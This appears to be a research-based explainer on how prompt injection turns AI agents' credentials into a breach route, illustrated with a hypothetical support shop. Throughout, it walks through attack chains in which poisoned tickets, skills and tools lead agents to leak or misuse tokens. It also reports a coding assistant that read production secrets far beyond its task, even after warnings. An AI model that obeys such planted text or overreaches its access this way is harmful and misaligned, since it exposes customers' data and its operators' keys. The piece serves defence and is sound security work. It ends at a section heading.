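# How poisoned instructions reach the credentials of AI agents and turn a contained compromise into a full breach

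## How AI agents hold credentials and why instructions can reach them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act in other systems, for example by searching a mailbox, changing a file, querying a database or issuing a refund. To use those systems, an agent needs credentials, meaning passwords, keys, tokens and anything else that proves an identity or a permission. An agent chooses its actions partly from the text it reads, and people outside the organisation that runs it write much of that text. Anyone who can put words where an agent will read them can try to steer what it does with its credentials. Such words, or code that an attacker plants in the same way, are poisoned instructions. The attack has been called prompt injection since 2022.

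A manipulated agent is a nuisance if it can only write rude replies, but a serious problem if it can open a customer database. The problem is worse if that database contains a credential for the payment system.

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle customer support. The agent reads tickets that anyone can submit through a web form, looks up orders using a token for the customer database, and drafts replies.

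### One request, from the task to the database

The model reaches the database only through the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls, holds its permissions and shows it the results. An employee types a task, such as answering the morning's tickets about late deliveries. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the employee's task and the first ticket into one long text, called the context. The model takes this text as input and produces more text. When a reply depends on an order history, the model outputs a tool call, which contains the name of a tool (here the customer lookup) and its arguments (here a customer number). The harness recognises the call, attaches the database token and sends the request. The database service checks the token and returns the record. The harness adds the record to the context, and the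 model produces its next output, which may be another call or the finished reply. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) find this loop in a range of deployed and open-source agents.

A tool call need not contain a credential. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The sample call in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* contains the name of a search tool, one search term and some information about the client software, but no key or token in the body. So the model chooses the action, and the harness supplies the credential that authorizes it. The database receives a well-formed request with a valid token, and nothing in the request shows whether the employee's task or a stranger's ticket prompted it.

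Real deployments tend to have more parties than the shop. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists a user, a host application, one or more MCP clients and servers, one or more servers that issue tokens, and the databases and internal services behind them that hold the data. These parties may belong to different organisations, and at each hop some component has to determine whose request it is handling.

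### Keys, tokens and accounts

The simplest credential for a program is an API key, a long random string that a service issues and the program sends with each request. It usually works until somebody revokes it. A password does the same job for a person, and people used to give their passwords to applications that acted for them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this practice. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text, and gets more access than it needs. The owner can shut out one application only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects.

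OAuth replaces the shared password with a token made for the purpose. It has four roles: the resource owner, who can grant access to some data; the resource server, which hosts the data; the client, the application that wants access; and the authorization server, which issues tokens. Suppose the shop's support manager connects the agent to the customer database. The harness, as the client, sends her browser to the authorization server. She logs in there, so the harness never receives her password, and she approves the access the harness has requested, a step called OAuth consent. Her browser returns to the harness with a short code, which the harness exchanges for an access token. The harness then sends that token to the database with each request. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, maps the roles onto MCP in much the same way, with the MCP server as resource server and the agent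 or its host application as client.

Access tokens expire, and the one in a sample response in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) lasts one hour. To spare the owner from logging in again each time, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the service that holds the data. Tabata expects long-running agent work to make refresh tokens more common, since an agent may keep running long after the person who started it has stopped working. A thief with a usable refresh token can keep obtaining access after the original access token expires.

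Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Most API keys work like this too. An attacker who copies the shop's database token can therefore use it from a laptop just as the shop's own server would, unless the database applies some further check.

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own rights. The closest OAuth equivalent is the client credentials grant, in which a client proves its own identity to get a token for its own resources or for resources someone has already arranged for it to access. Nobody approves the access at the time of use. If the shop gives its agent a service account, the agent has the same rights whichever employee assigns the task.

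A token's scope is the set of operations it permits, such as reading customer records. Its audience is the service the authorization server issued it for, which is the only service that should accept it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that a client that asks for several scopes at several services is in effect asking for every scope at every service. If the harness requests one token with read and write scopes for both the customer database and the billing system, it is requesting four rights, including write access to the billing system, which nobody may have meant it to have. If a service doesn't check a token's audience, an attacker can take a token meant for another service and use it there, a threat that Jones and Hardt list as token redirect.

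An agent often acts for someone, such as an employee, and its token may or may not show this. Under impersonation, as Jones and colleagues define it, any service that receives the token cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both the employee and the agent acting for her. A service account acting on its own behalf involves neither. After an incident, the database log might therefore list either an employee who opened four thousand customer records in a night or an agent that did so in her name. Delegation gives the better record, but McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards supply building blocks for it without a consistent way to represent the delegated actor across token formats. The profile McGuinness proposes to fill this gap is an individual draft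 from April 2026, not an adopted standard.

### Where the credentials sit

The harness has to find the token somewhere, and the place goes a long way towards deciding who else can find it.

The worst place to keep a credential is the model's context. Credentials get there when a developer pastes a key into the standing instructions, or when a tool returns a document that happens to contain a password. The model can repeat anything in its context, including in the arguments of a call to an outside address.

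Environment variables are named values that an operating system gives a program when it starts. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Authorization* (2026), a tool server should take its credentials from these variables if it communicates with the agent through standard input and output, as servers on a user's own machine usually do. Authorization is optional in MCP. The model does not see these values by default, but programs normally pass their environment to the programs they start, so an agent with permission to run commands may well have access to them. Command-line tools also often store login details in the user's home directory, and an agent with permission to read that directory may be able to read them.

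A connector store keeps tokens in a separate service, often run by the agent's supplier, and releases one when a tool call needs it. If the store is well made, neither the model nor the commands it issues can access the token. The drawback is that the store holds many users' tokens in one place.

Copies of credentials also end up in places nobody intended. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address, largely because servers are very likely to log the address with the token in it.

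### Instructions and data in one text

This matters mainly because the model can follow instructions from sources other than the employee. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparison with an older attack. In SQL injection, a visitor types text into a web form that carelessly passes it straight into a database query, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and delivers the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command.

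A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. It receives a single sequence of tokens (here meaning fragments of words, not access credentials) and predicts the next one. The employee's task and the customer's ticket differ in their position, their wording and any markers the developer has put around them, but none of these forces the model to treat the ticket only as data. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV, which a screening system then treats as an instruction to approve the candidate. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

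Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by training a model to rank their instructions above anything in retrieved content, marking that content as data, or running a detector over it. David C objects that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none internally. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, though this is a practitioner's judgement and he offers no proof. Training may well push the success rate of attacks very low, but the shop would still be at risk because tickets are free to send and an attacker can reword one and try again.

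Lan and colleagues tested an agent with hardly any defences. It automatically fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned, and the poisoned instructions were in parts of the page that a user might never look at, such as its title and description. Over 480 runs, the agent sent secret data to the attacker's server with a probability of about 0.89. Checks on the agent's final reply missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks because the reply looked harmless. The 0.89 figure is not an estimate for commercial products, since the agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, with minimal standing instructions, and the experimenters had deliberately put the secret in its context. The result about the replies seems to me more likely to hold up.

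 A harmful tool call and a helpful answer can come out of the same run, whichever model produces them.

Poison can enter an agent by several routes:

- content that the agent reads during a task, such as a ticket, an email or a web page;
- tool descriptions, which a tool's supplier writes and the harness places in the context;
- skills, which are reusable packages of instructions (sometimes with scripts) that an agent loads to learn a task, and project files that it reads when it starts work;
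- stored memory, through which a single poisoned note can return in later sessions;
- code inside a tool, which runs with the tool's permissions whatever the model outputs.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met the underlying problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory. To let it write that file, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and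 the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy argues that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence. He finds problems with each obvious repair. A check for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and a check for the directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The rule for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen logical operators. The underlying problem, he writes, is that the compiler "serves two masters". It used the invoker's authority to write the invoker's output and its own licence to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone without its authority induces to use that authority on their behalf.

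At the shop, the agent and its harness play the compiler's role, and the database token corresponds to the compiler's licence. The customer number in a lookup call corresponds to the file name, and another customer's record to the billing file. The agent's position is worse in one respect. The Tymshare user was entitled to run the compiler, and the name he typed went into one known slot. The author of a ticket has no authority over the support agent, yet any sentence in the ticket may affect any argument of any call. The old ambiguity was about which principal the deputy was serving, while Lan and colleagues place the new one in what the principal intended. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends designing on the assumption that some confusion will remain.

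Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, the compiler would hold another for the statistics file, and a file name alone would not open a file. The security company Quarkslab reached a similar solution with a medical assistant it built as a demonstration. The assistant's lookup tool accepted a patient number from the model and returned the matching record. A stricter standing instruction stopped a logged-in patient from getting someone else's record by asking for it outright, but an instruction hidden in a document still obtained the record. The fix was to have the tool compare the number with the logged-in patient's or, more simply, take the number from the login session instead of the model. The model tested dates from early 2024, so the demonstration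 does not show how easily a current model could be manipulated, but the fix does not depend on the model.

The support agent is harder to protect than the medical assistant. A patient is allowed to see only their own record, but a support employee is allowed to open any customer's, so checking who is logged in would not stop the poisoned lookup.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), sets out design principles, two of which apply directly to the shop. One, least privilege, requires every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when misuse is suspected. An agent that works on one ticket at a time clearly violates this principle if its token gives access to every customer's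 record.

The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which records the morning's tickets will require. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. At the shop, the agent would open a ticket and from then on could access only the record of the customer who wrote it. This would work fairly well, provided the harness can identify the customer without relying on the ticket's text.

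Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this presupposes a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. The shop's database checks every request, but it verifies only the token, which identifies the employee or the agent. It doesn't see the sentence in the ticket that prompted the lookup, so a request prompted by the ticket's author passes as the employee's or agent's own. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check to save time. A token raises the same concern, since it records an approval given an hour or a month ago, and a service may keep accepting it after the reasons for the approval have lapsed.

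They did not see the principles as absolute rules, and thought a violation was best treated as a warning that the design needs careful review. That seems about right for agents, because a support agent with only the access it was certain to need would answer very few tickets.

### Theft, misuse in place and corrupted grants

A poisoned instruction that the agent follows can threaten the shop's credentials in three ways. First, the agent can give the token away, and the attacker can then use it from elsewhere until it expires or someone revokes it. Second, the agent can misuse the token itself, for instance by looking up a stranger's record and pasting it into the reply to the ticket. The token then never leaves the harness, and the log may look like normal activity. Third, the agent can help the attacker obtain a new token by giving the support manager a plausible reason to approve an application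 that the attacker controls. If she approves it, the authorization server issues a genuine token to that application.

An attack may combine these, but a defence against one may not stop the others. For example, a credential broker is a trusted component that adds the credential to an agent's request, so the agent never holds it. This guards against theft of the credential from the agent, but the agent can still look up a stranger's record through the broker.

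### Foothold, containment and full breach

An attacker's foothold is the first component or identity they control. At the shop, it is the support agent, for as long as the poisoned ticket steers it. David C advises judging such a foothold by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. This is sensible because the designer cannot predict which tool calls the attacker will manage to trigger.

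Containment is the set of limits the shop has placed on the agent in case something goes wrong. These limits cover the tools the harness offers, the scope of the token, and the network addresses the agent can connect to. Suppose the shop can tolerate a badly answered ticket and the exposure of the ticket author's own record, but wants to protect every other customer's record and the billing system. The attacker's reach is everything they can come to control from the foothold, through any chain of steps. A compromise is a full breach if the attacker's reach includes something the containment was meant to protect.

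If the agent's token can read every record, an attacker needs only one step for a full breach, which is to have poisoned instructions make the agent look up another customer's record. If the token covers only the ticket author's record, the attacker needs a further step, perhaps using a password that an employee left in the notes on that record, or a second agent that reads the support agent's output and holds a token for the billing system. An example from Saltzer and Schroeder shows why such chains of steps are hard to rule out. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a file, one has to check the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change those permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

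## Theft of credentials that an agent can read

An agent's credential is easiest to steal when the agent can read it. Suppose a developer at the shop once pasted the customer database token into the support agent's standing instructions to fix a login problem, and forgot to remove it. The token is then in the context of every run and in the log that the harness keeps of each run. A ticket arrives with a poisoned instruction, and the agent follows it by fetching a web page whose address includes the token. The attacker, who runs the server at that address, copies the token and uses it from a laptop. The employee who assigned the ticket sees only an ordinary reply about a late parcel.

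### From a readable secret to a stolen one

Secrets often become readable because someone wanted to save time. Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, read a project's instruction file at the start of every session. *The New .env*, a study by the security vendor Radware, describes live keys in these files, some of them in notes on how to fix an invalid key. GitGuardian, a secret-scanning company, counted 24,008 unique secrets in files that configure MCP connections, according to the security vendor Endor Labs.

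A skill may be able to obtain a secret without anyone pasting it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine. A script in a skill can therefore read the same environment variables and cloud login files as the agent's own process. Unit 42, the research team at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, concludes that a malicious skill can obtain credentials without a conventional exploit because it already acts with the agent's authority.

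Secrets that an agent can read get copied to other places. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer before it runs a command. If the developer approves and chooses not to be asked again, it saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security vendor Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file, with 2,539 secrets in 1,994 code repositories. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agent memory files and handoff notes. Common scanning tools missed many of the passwords in saved commands because the tools look for the distinctive format of a key, and a password can be an ordinary word. Sonar, another vendor, says copies may also be in the data that a model provider retains.

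Deleting the visible copy of a credential may not help much. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a GitGuardian test in which an agent searched a repository with nine planted credentials. A developer had added one of the keys and removed it in the next commit, but the agent recovered it from the repository's history.

Next, something has to trigger the disclosure, such as a sentence in a ticket, an instruction in a skill, or a question from someone who has reached the agent's chat window. Code inside a tool can also read a credential file and send it away without the model having to output anything about the secret.

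The attacker then has to get the secret out. The agent can put it in a reply, in the arguments of a tool call, or in a file that it later publishes. A tool's code can also send it over its own network connection. Blocking one of these channels leaves the others open, so a company that checks every outgoing reply for tokens may still lose one through a web request.

Once attackers have stolen a secret, they no longer need the compromised agent and may use the secret very soon. In one case that Microsoft disclosed, an attacking agent was pulling data from a cloud vault five minutes after it began searching GitHub for leaked secrets.

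An agent can still finish the employee's task during a theft, as it did in Lan and colleagues' test with poisoned web pages, so its visible answer can look normal. If the theft happens in a tool's code, even the model's context may contain no trace of it, because the harness passes the model only what the tool returns.

### How often skills leak credentials

Much of the evidence on the first two steps, a readable secret and its copies, comes from a study of skills by Chen and colleagues. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, as of February 12, 2026. They used a keyword search to exclude 8,343 that never mentioned anything like a credential. For the rest, they checked whether the written instructions combined a credential with a verb such as "send" or "store", and whether the code passed a credential to a function that transmits, logs or saves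 data. These checks left 3,156 candidates.

The researchers ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in an isolated container and gave it fake credentials, each with a marker unique to that skill. They watched the container's network traffic, files and program output for the markers. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with poisoned instructions in outside content it had to read, such as a web page. A skill went on to human review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one poisoned run.

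Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that met this test. They judged 907 benign because sending the credential was both disclosed and necessary, as when a weather skill sends a weather key to the weather service. The other 520 skills, 3.1 per cent of the sample, exposed credentials in ways that their stated purpose did not require.

The reviewers attributed the problems in 437 of these skills to negligence and in 83 to malice. They counted 1,371 separate issues in the negligent group and 337 in the malicious one. Judging intent is partly subjective, but the reviewers agreed well with each other (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

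In a typical careless leak, a developer adds a line that prints a token while testing, then publishes the skill without removing it. In ordinary software, the token would appear on the developer's screen or in a local log. An agent's harness adds what a program prints to the model's context, so anyone who can influence the model can try to extract the token. Printing and similar exposure made up 1,007 of the 1,371 careless issues, or 73.5 per cent, and affected 352 skills. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and a refresh token. Among the other types of leak, 107 skills had credentials written directly into their files, 77 passed them through insecure places such as command-line arguments, and five left them behind in temporary files or similar remnants. One skill can leak in several ways, so the counts of skills overlap.

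A token in the agent's context is exposed but not yet stolen. Secrets appeared in program output in 394 of the 520 skills, whereas 68 skills sent credentials to an attacker's address. The figure of 68 is the better estimate of how many skills in the sample stole credentials themselves.

The most telling result about poisoned instructions concerns 237 careless skills that exposed a credential when the content they read was poisoned. On ordinary tasks they behaved normally, with at most one sign of a leak in three runs, so a buyer who tried one for an afternoon would probably see nothing wrong.

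This also complicates one of Chen and colleagues' headline figures, that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6 per cent) leak credentials during normal execution. But by their own classification, only 283 skills leaked in two or more of the three ordinary runs. "Normal execution" seems to mean that the attacker needs no special privileges, not that the leak happens without an attacker. They also report that the remaining 54 skills showed no leak at run time, although every skill had to show some sign of one to reach the reviewers. These discrepancies do not affect the overall rate of 3.1 per cent.

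Malicious skills tended to hide a harmful function behind a harmless one. One offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. By the paper's count, 31 of the 83 malicious skills (37.3 per cent) combined methods such as disguised code and remote control of the machine. Across all 520 skills, careless and malicious together, reviewers needed both the written instructions and the code to identify 76.3 per cent of cases. A scanner that reads only code could detect that a program was sending data somewhere, but not whether the user had been told it would.

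AI coding tools may be adding to the careless cases. About 72 per cent of the skills with credentials in their files had commit messages that mentioned an AI assistant, but this alone shows little because the study doesn't give the share for skills without leaks. According to GitGuardian figures quoted by Endor Labs, 3.2 per cent of commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets, against a baseline of 1.5 per cent. Differences between the people who use coding agents and other developers, such as their experience or the kind of project they work on, could explain some of that gap.

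Chen and colleagues reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which began acting within 48 hours. It permanently removed the 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6 per cent of the cases with credentials in files. But anyone can copy a public repository, and deleting a credential from the original does not delete it from the copies. More than 50 independent copies still contained credentials that developers had removed, so the only reliable remedy for a published key is to revoke it.

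The study covers one marketplace, and its sandbox stopped each run after two minutes. Code that waits for a particular date or user could have passed as harmless, so the count of 83 malicious skills is probably too low.

### Counting malicious skills

Snyk (2026), a security software vendor, published its ToxicSkills audit of 3,984 skills from two other registries, ClawHub and skills.sh, in the same month as that snapshot. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through messaging apps. Snyk claimed in the headline to have found 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36 per cent of skills, but the audit's own results support neither claim.

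| What Snyk counted | Skills | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| At least one critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| Flagged for prompt injection | about 104 | 2.6% |
| Confirmed malicious by human review | 76 | 1.9% |

The largest count includes skills that merely fetch web pages or have access to a payment account. These features create risk, but a skill that summarises news has to fetch the news. The count for prompt injection assumes that the 2.6 per cent rate Snyk published for ClawHub applies to the whole scan. Among the confirmed malicious skills, 91 per cent contained prompt injection and all contained malicious code. Snyk thinks the injected instructions prepare the agent to run code that it might otherwise reject. This is plausible, but the audit did not measure how often agents complied.

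Snyk also says that its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills at skills.sh. Both tests were rather easy, because the confirmed cases came from an audit that used the same scanner, and popular skills are likely to be cleaner than the rest. The first test therefore could not measure how many malicious skills the scanner missed. On ClawHub as a whole, the malicious-code detector flagged 5.3 per cent of skills, nearly three times the share that reviewers confirmed as malicious.

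Other counts differ a great deal. Koi, a security vendor, first reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12 per cent, and by February 16 had found 824 among more than 10,700. In the SkillsMP sample the share was about half of one per cent. The marketplaces differ, and so do the rules for counting. Snyk counts a skill again if someone republishes it under a new name, while the SkillsMP study looked only for skills that expose credentials. There is therefore no good basis yet for a single figure, but all three studies found malicious skills on public marketplaces. When Snyk ran its audit, an attacker needed only a text file and a week-old GitHub account to publish another on ClawHub.

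### Skills that turn malicious later

A count on one day also misses skills that become malicious later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh that imitated skills for two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The Paperclip imitations were clean while they first gathered installs, so a user who read them in full in June would have found nothing malicious. On July 11, 2026, the attackers added malicious instructions and code, and the skills continued to trend on the registry for the rest of the month.

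The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the altered skills directed agents to search for SSH keys (which give remote access to a computer), cloud credentials, database logins and access tokens, and to send them to the attackers with details of the machine. The malware included a small program that downloaded a second one to collect the credentials, so the attackers could keep the main harmful code off the registry, where a scanner might have found it.

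By August 2 the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family, but the number of people who lost a credential is unknown. Zenity Labs says the counters do not represent unique users. One person may install a skill many times, and an automated build system may do so hourly. Some of the installs also date from before July 11, when the skills were still clean.

Vercel, which owns the registry, and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing about them, but users had to delete the installed copies themselves. Zenity (2026) announced the research together with a free service that runs skills in a contained environment to observe what they do, so it has a commercial interest here. It is sensible to run a skill as well as read it, although these skills would also have passed a test in June. Pinning a skill to a reviewed version would have helped more, as long as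 that version did not fetch instructions from elsewhere when it ran. In the ToxicSkills audit, 2.9 per cent of ClawHub skills fetched instructions in this way.

### Malicious code inside a tool

Marketplaces could try to catch harmful tools by scanning their code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. It first lists 13 harmful behaviours, sorted by what they damage. Five affect confidentiality, including searching for a credential file, sending a local file to an attacker, and using a stolen key for unauthorised requests. Four affect the integrity of data or code, such as deleting records or downloading an unknown program, and four affect availability, such as encrypting the agent's files.

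The team then had language models write tools with each behaviour. An automatic checker ran every tool in a controlled environment with fake data and accepted it only if the harm occurred and the code differed enough from earlier examples. This produced 1,300 purely malicious tools. They also inserted malicious code into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces and kept 4,846 unaltered tools for comparison. The models' safety training did not prevent any of this, and a working malicious tool from a commercial model cost between one and four US cents on average.

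The team ran 130 of the altered tools by hand to see whether they still worked. All 130 did their advertised job and also carried out the hidden behaviour. In the shop, an order-lookup tool like this would return the correct order every time while copying the token file, so no wrong answer would reveal the theft to the employee or the model.

The scanners did poorly. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, missed almost everything. Cisco's scanner for MCP tools missed 90 per cent of the altered tools that searched for credentials, and scanners from AntGroup and Tencent missed 71 and 67 per cent. Bandit, a general checker for insecure Python code, missed only 5 per cent of these, but it also flagged more than half of the benign repositories in every category.

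Combining all six scanners reduced the miss rate for credential searching to about 4 per cent, but it also flagged roughly two thirds of the benign repositories. Suppose 19 of a marketplace's 1,000 tools are malicious, the same share that the ToxicSkills audit confirmed for skills. At these rates, the combined scanner would catch about 18 of the 19 but raise around 640 false alarms, so many that a reviewer would soon start to skim them.

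In the same data, Cisco's scanner did better when the altered tool sent a local file to an outside address. It missed only 20 per cent of these cases, and it flagged fewer than 2 per cent of legitimate repositories in any category. Credential searching is harder to detect because the test counted any tool that found and read the file holding credentials, and many legitimate tools read such a file when they start. Code that sends the file away is much more suspicious, so scanners may be more useful for detecting when a secret is sent out than when it is collected.

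However, these tools were made in a laboratory. They sent their data to an address on the same machine, which scanners may have been less likely to flag than a real attacker's server. Real attackers can also rewrite a tool until public scanners no longer flag it, and the test did not cover this.

### A stolen key and a careless agent

The next two cases did not involve a poisoned skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login (METR, 2026). A flaw in the AI-written code of the agents' dashboard silently switched off the login check, leaving the dashboard open to the internet for several days. The server held a key to METR's account for publicly available models.

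An attacker found the dashboard, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites for names related to AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its key and set up a way to return to the server later. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed the theft for so long. Its staff often run very large evaluations and were used to odd errors about usage limits. Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that had hit those limits. METR paid nothing for the credits, so it received no bill that could have alerted it, and it had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key. Every request carried a valid key, so to the provider the theft would have looked like a month of heavy use by an evaluation company.

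The damage was limited to the credits. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, and the stolen key did not work for unreleased models or models without safeguards. Investigators found no compromise beyond that key. The breach stayed contained because METR had kept its more valuable credentials away from the machine the attacker reached. METR later tightened its rules on putting its credentials on personal machines and added spending alerts where it could.

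The second case involved no attacker. Udinmwen (2026) reports it from NordLayer, a vendor of business security software, in *'I leaked secrets'*. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find a configuration file and instead collected all the computer's environment variables, including live passwords. Over ten sessions, despite warnings from earlier ones, it repeatedly read entire configuration files that held production passwords and tokens for a personnel system.

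This vendor's account of a single agent shows how the first two steps of a theft can happen during ordinary work, but not how common such behaviour is. The assistant needed perhaps one setting but loaded everything around it, and each session could leave another copy in a context or a transcript. The assistant later admitted the leak, which gave the article its title, but the admission is only generated text, so the company would need a record of the files that the harness had opened to learn which secrets to replace. The company could also have kept the production passwords out of the assistant's reach, as a code review rarely requires them.

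### Whether a model's refusal protects the secret

Developers train models to refuse requests for secrets. In 2026, Okta, a vendor of identity software, tested whether that is enough with an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kirk and Daly conclude in *Phishing the agent* that people cannot always trust agents to protect the credentials they hold.

IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes a main experiment in which Okta's team gave an agent full access to a computer, including its store of passwords, and assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's messaging account. The agent could refuse risky actions, but over a series of messages the team got it to send an access token to the attacker's chat. Whether it refused depended on the text in its context about who was asking and what had happened so far, and the attacker could influence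 both.

The experiment gave the attacker a strong start. Someone who controls the user's own account can give instructions that look entirely legitimate, whereas a ticket writer has to get the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. Kirk also says such attacks have to be long and slow. The result shows that refusal can fail, but the published account gives no success rate, and newer models may refuse more often.

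The SkillsMP study is closer to the situation of the ticket's author, because its poisoned instructions arrived in content that the skill read. The 237 skills that leaked mainly under those conditions were 7.5 per cent of the 3,156 candidates. So the poisoned content did not make most candidates leak a planted credential, at least in three attempts. An attacker on the internet can make many more attempts and can choose skills that are known to leak credentials.

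Refusal may also come too late. In the GitGuardian test with nine planted credentials, the agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, even when nobody had mentioned credentials. The model then declined to use them, but by then they were already in its context and perhaps in a transcript. The model also gets no request it could refuse when a tool's own code reads a credential file and sends it elsewhere.

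Kirk advises limiting the resources an agent can access and knowing what it is doing and on whose behalf. For the support agent, limiting access would mean removing the database token from its standing instructions and from every file that it or its tools can open. A thief who then took over the agent would find no token to copy, although the agent could still use the database.

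## Misuse of an agent's authority without stealing anything

Even if the support agent cannot read its database token, a poisoned ticket can make it look up another customer and put that customer's home address in the reply. The attacker has used the token without seeing it, because the agent made a valid call with a valid token on the attacker's behalf.

### Three conditions that must hold together

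This kind of attack requires an agent that reads text the attacker can influence and has authority over something valuable. The result must also reach the attacker or do harm where it is. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. His version covers only data theft, but an agent that can issue refunds can lose a shop money without sending the attacker any data.

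Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack. For example, an agent that reads tickets but can look up only public delivery times has no private data to leak. Removing a condition is hard in support work because the ticket system both supplies the untrusted text and provides a way to send data out, and the agent needs some private data to answer most tickets.

Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers have attempted prompt injection in public code repositories, targeting AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, the instruction was in a comment that a browser does not display but a model receives. Most of the detailed evidence, though, comes from security companies' demonstrations on their own systems, which give little idea of how often such attacks succeed in practice.

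### A support ticket that returned stored tokens

One of these demonstrations closely resembles the shop's situation. In TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, researchers from the security company Trend Micro simulated the support desk of a software business. An agent read tickets from a PostgreSQL database and was supposed to answer them in a table of comments, which customers could see on the support site. The same database had a table of authentication tokens, session tokens and API keys that the agent's service account could read but customers could not. The agent reached the database through an MCP server meant to be read-only.

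The researchers submitted a ticket that resembled an internal procedure. The agent followed it and made two database calls. The first read every stored token, and the second wrote them into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could collect them.

| Step | Check | Why the step went through |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket arrives | Web filter that looks for attack code | The ticket was plain prose |
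| The agent reads the ticket | Permissions of its database role | Reading tickets was its job |
| The agent reads the stored tokens | Permissions of its database role | The role could read that table |
| The agent writes to the comments | Read-only guard in the MCP server | The guard was faulty, and the role allowed the write |
| The attacker opens the ticket | Customer login | Customers may read replies to their own tickets |

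The attacker never saw the agent's own database credential. Misusing it through the agent still let the attacker steal many other credentials, because the comments contained tokens belonging to other people and services.

Only the read-only guard malfunctioned, because it relied on a setting that a query could undo. Datadog Security Labs disclosed the flaw in August 2025. Anthropic had already stopped supporting its original version of the server by then, but a packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads stayed on Docker Hub, a public software library, until early 2026. TrendAI argues that the flaw was harmless until someone connected an agent to the server, because no employee would type the necessary query by accident. An agent may well run that query if a ticket contains instructions to do so.

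The flaw is probably less important than it looks, because an agent whose job is to reply in the comments needs some permitted way to write there, and an attacker could use that instead. The broad read permission would allow the damage even if every guard worked.

### Why a limit on tables did not limit rows

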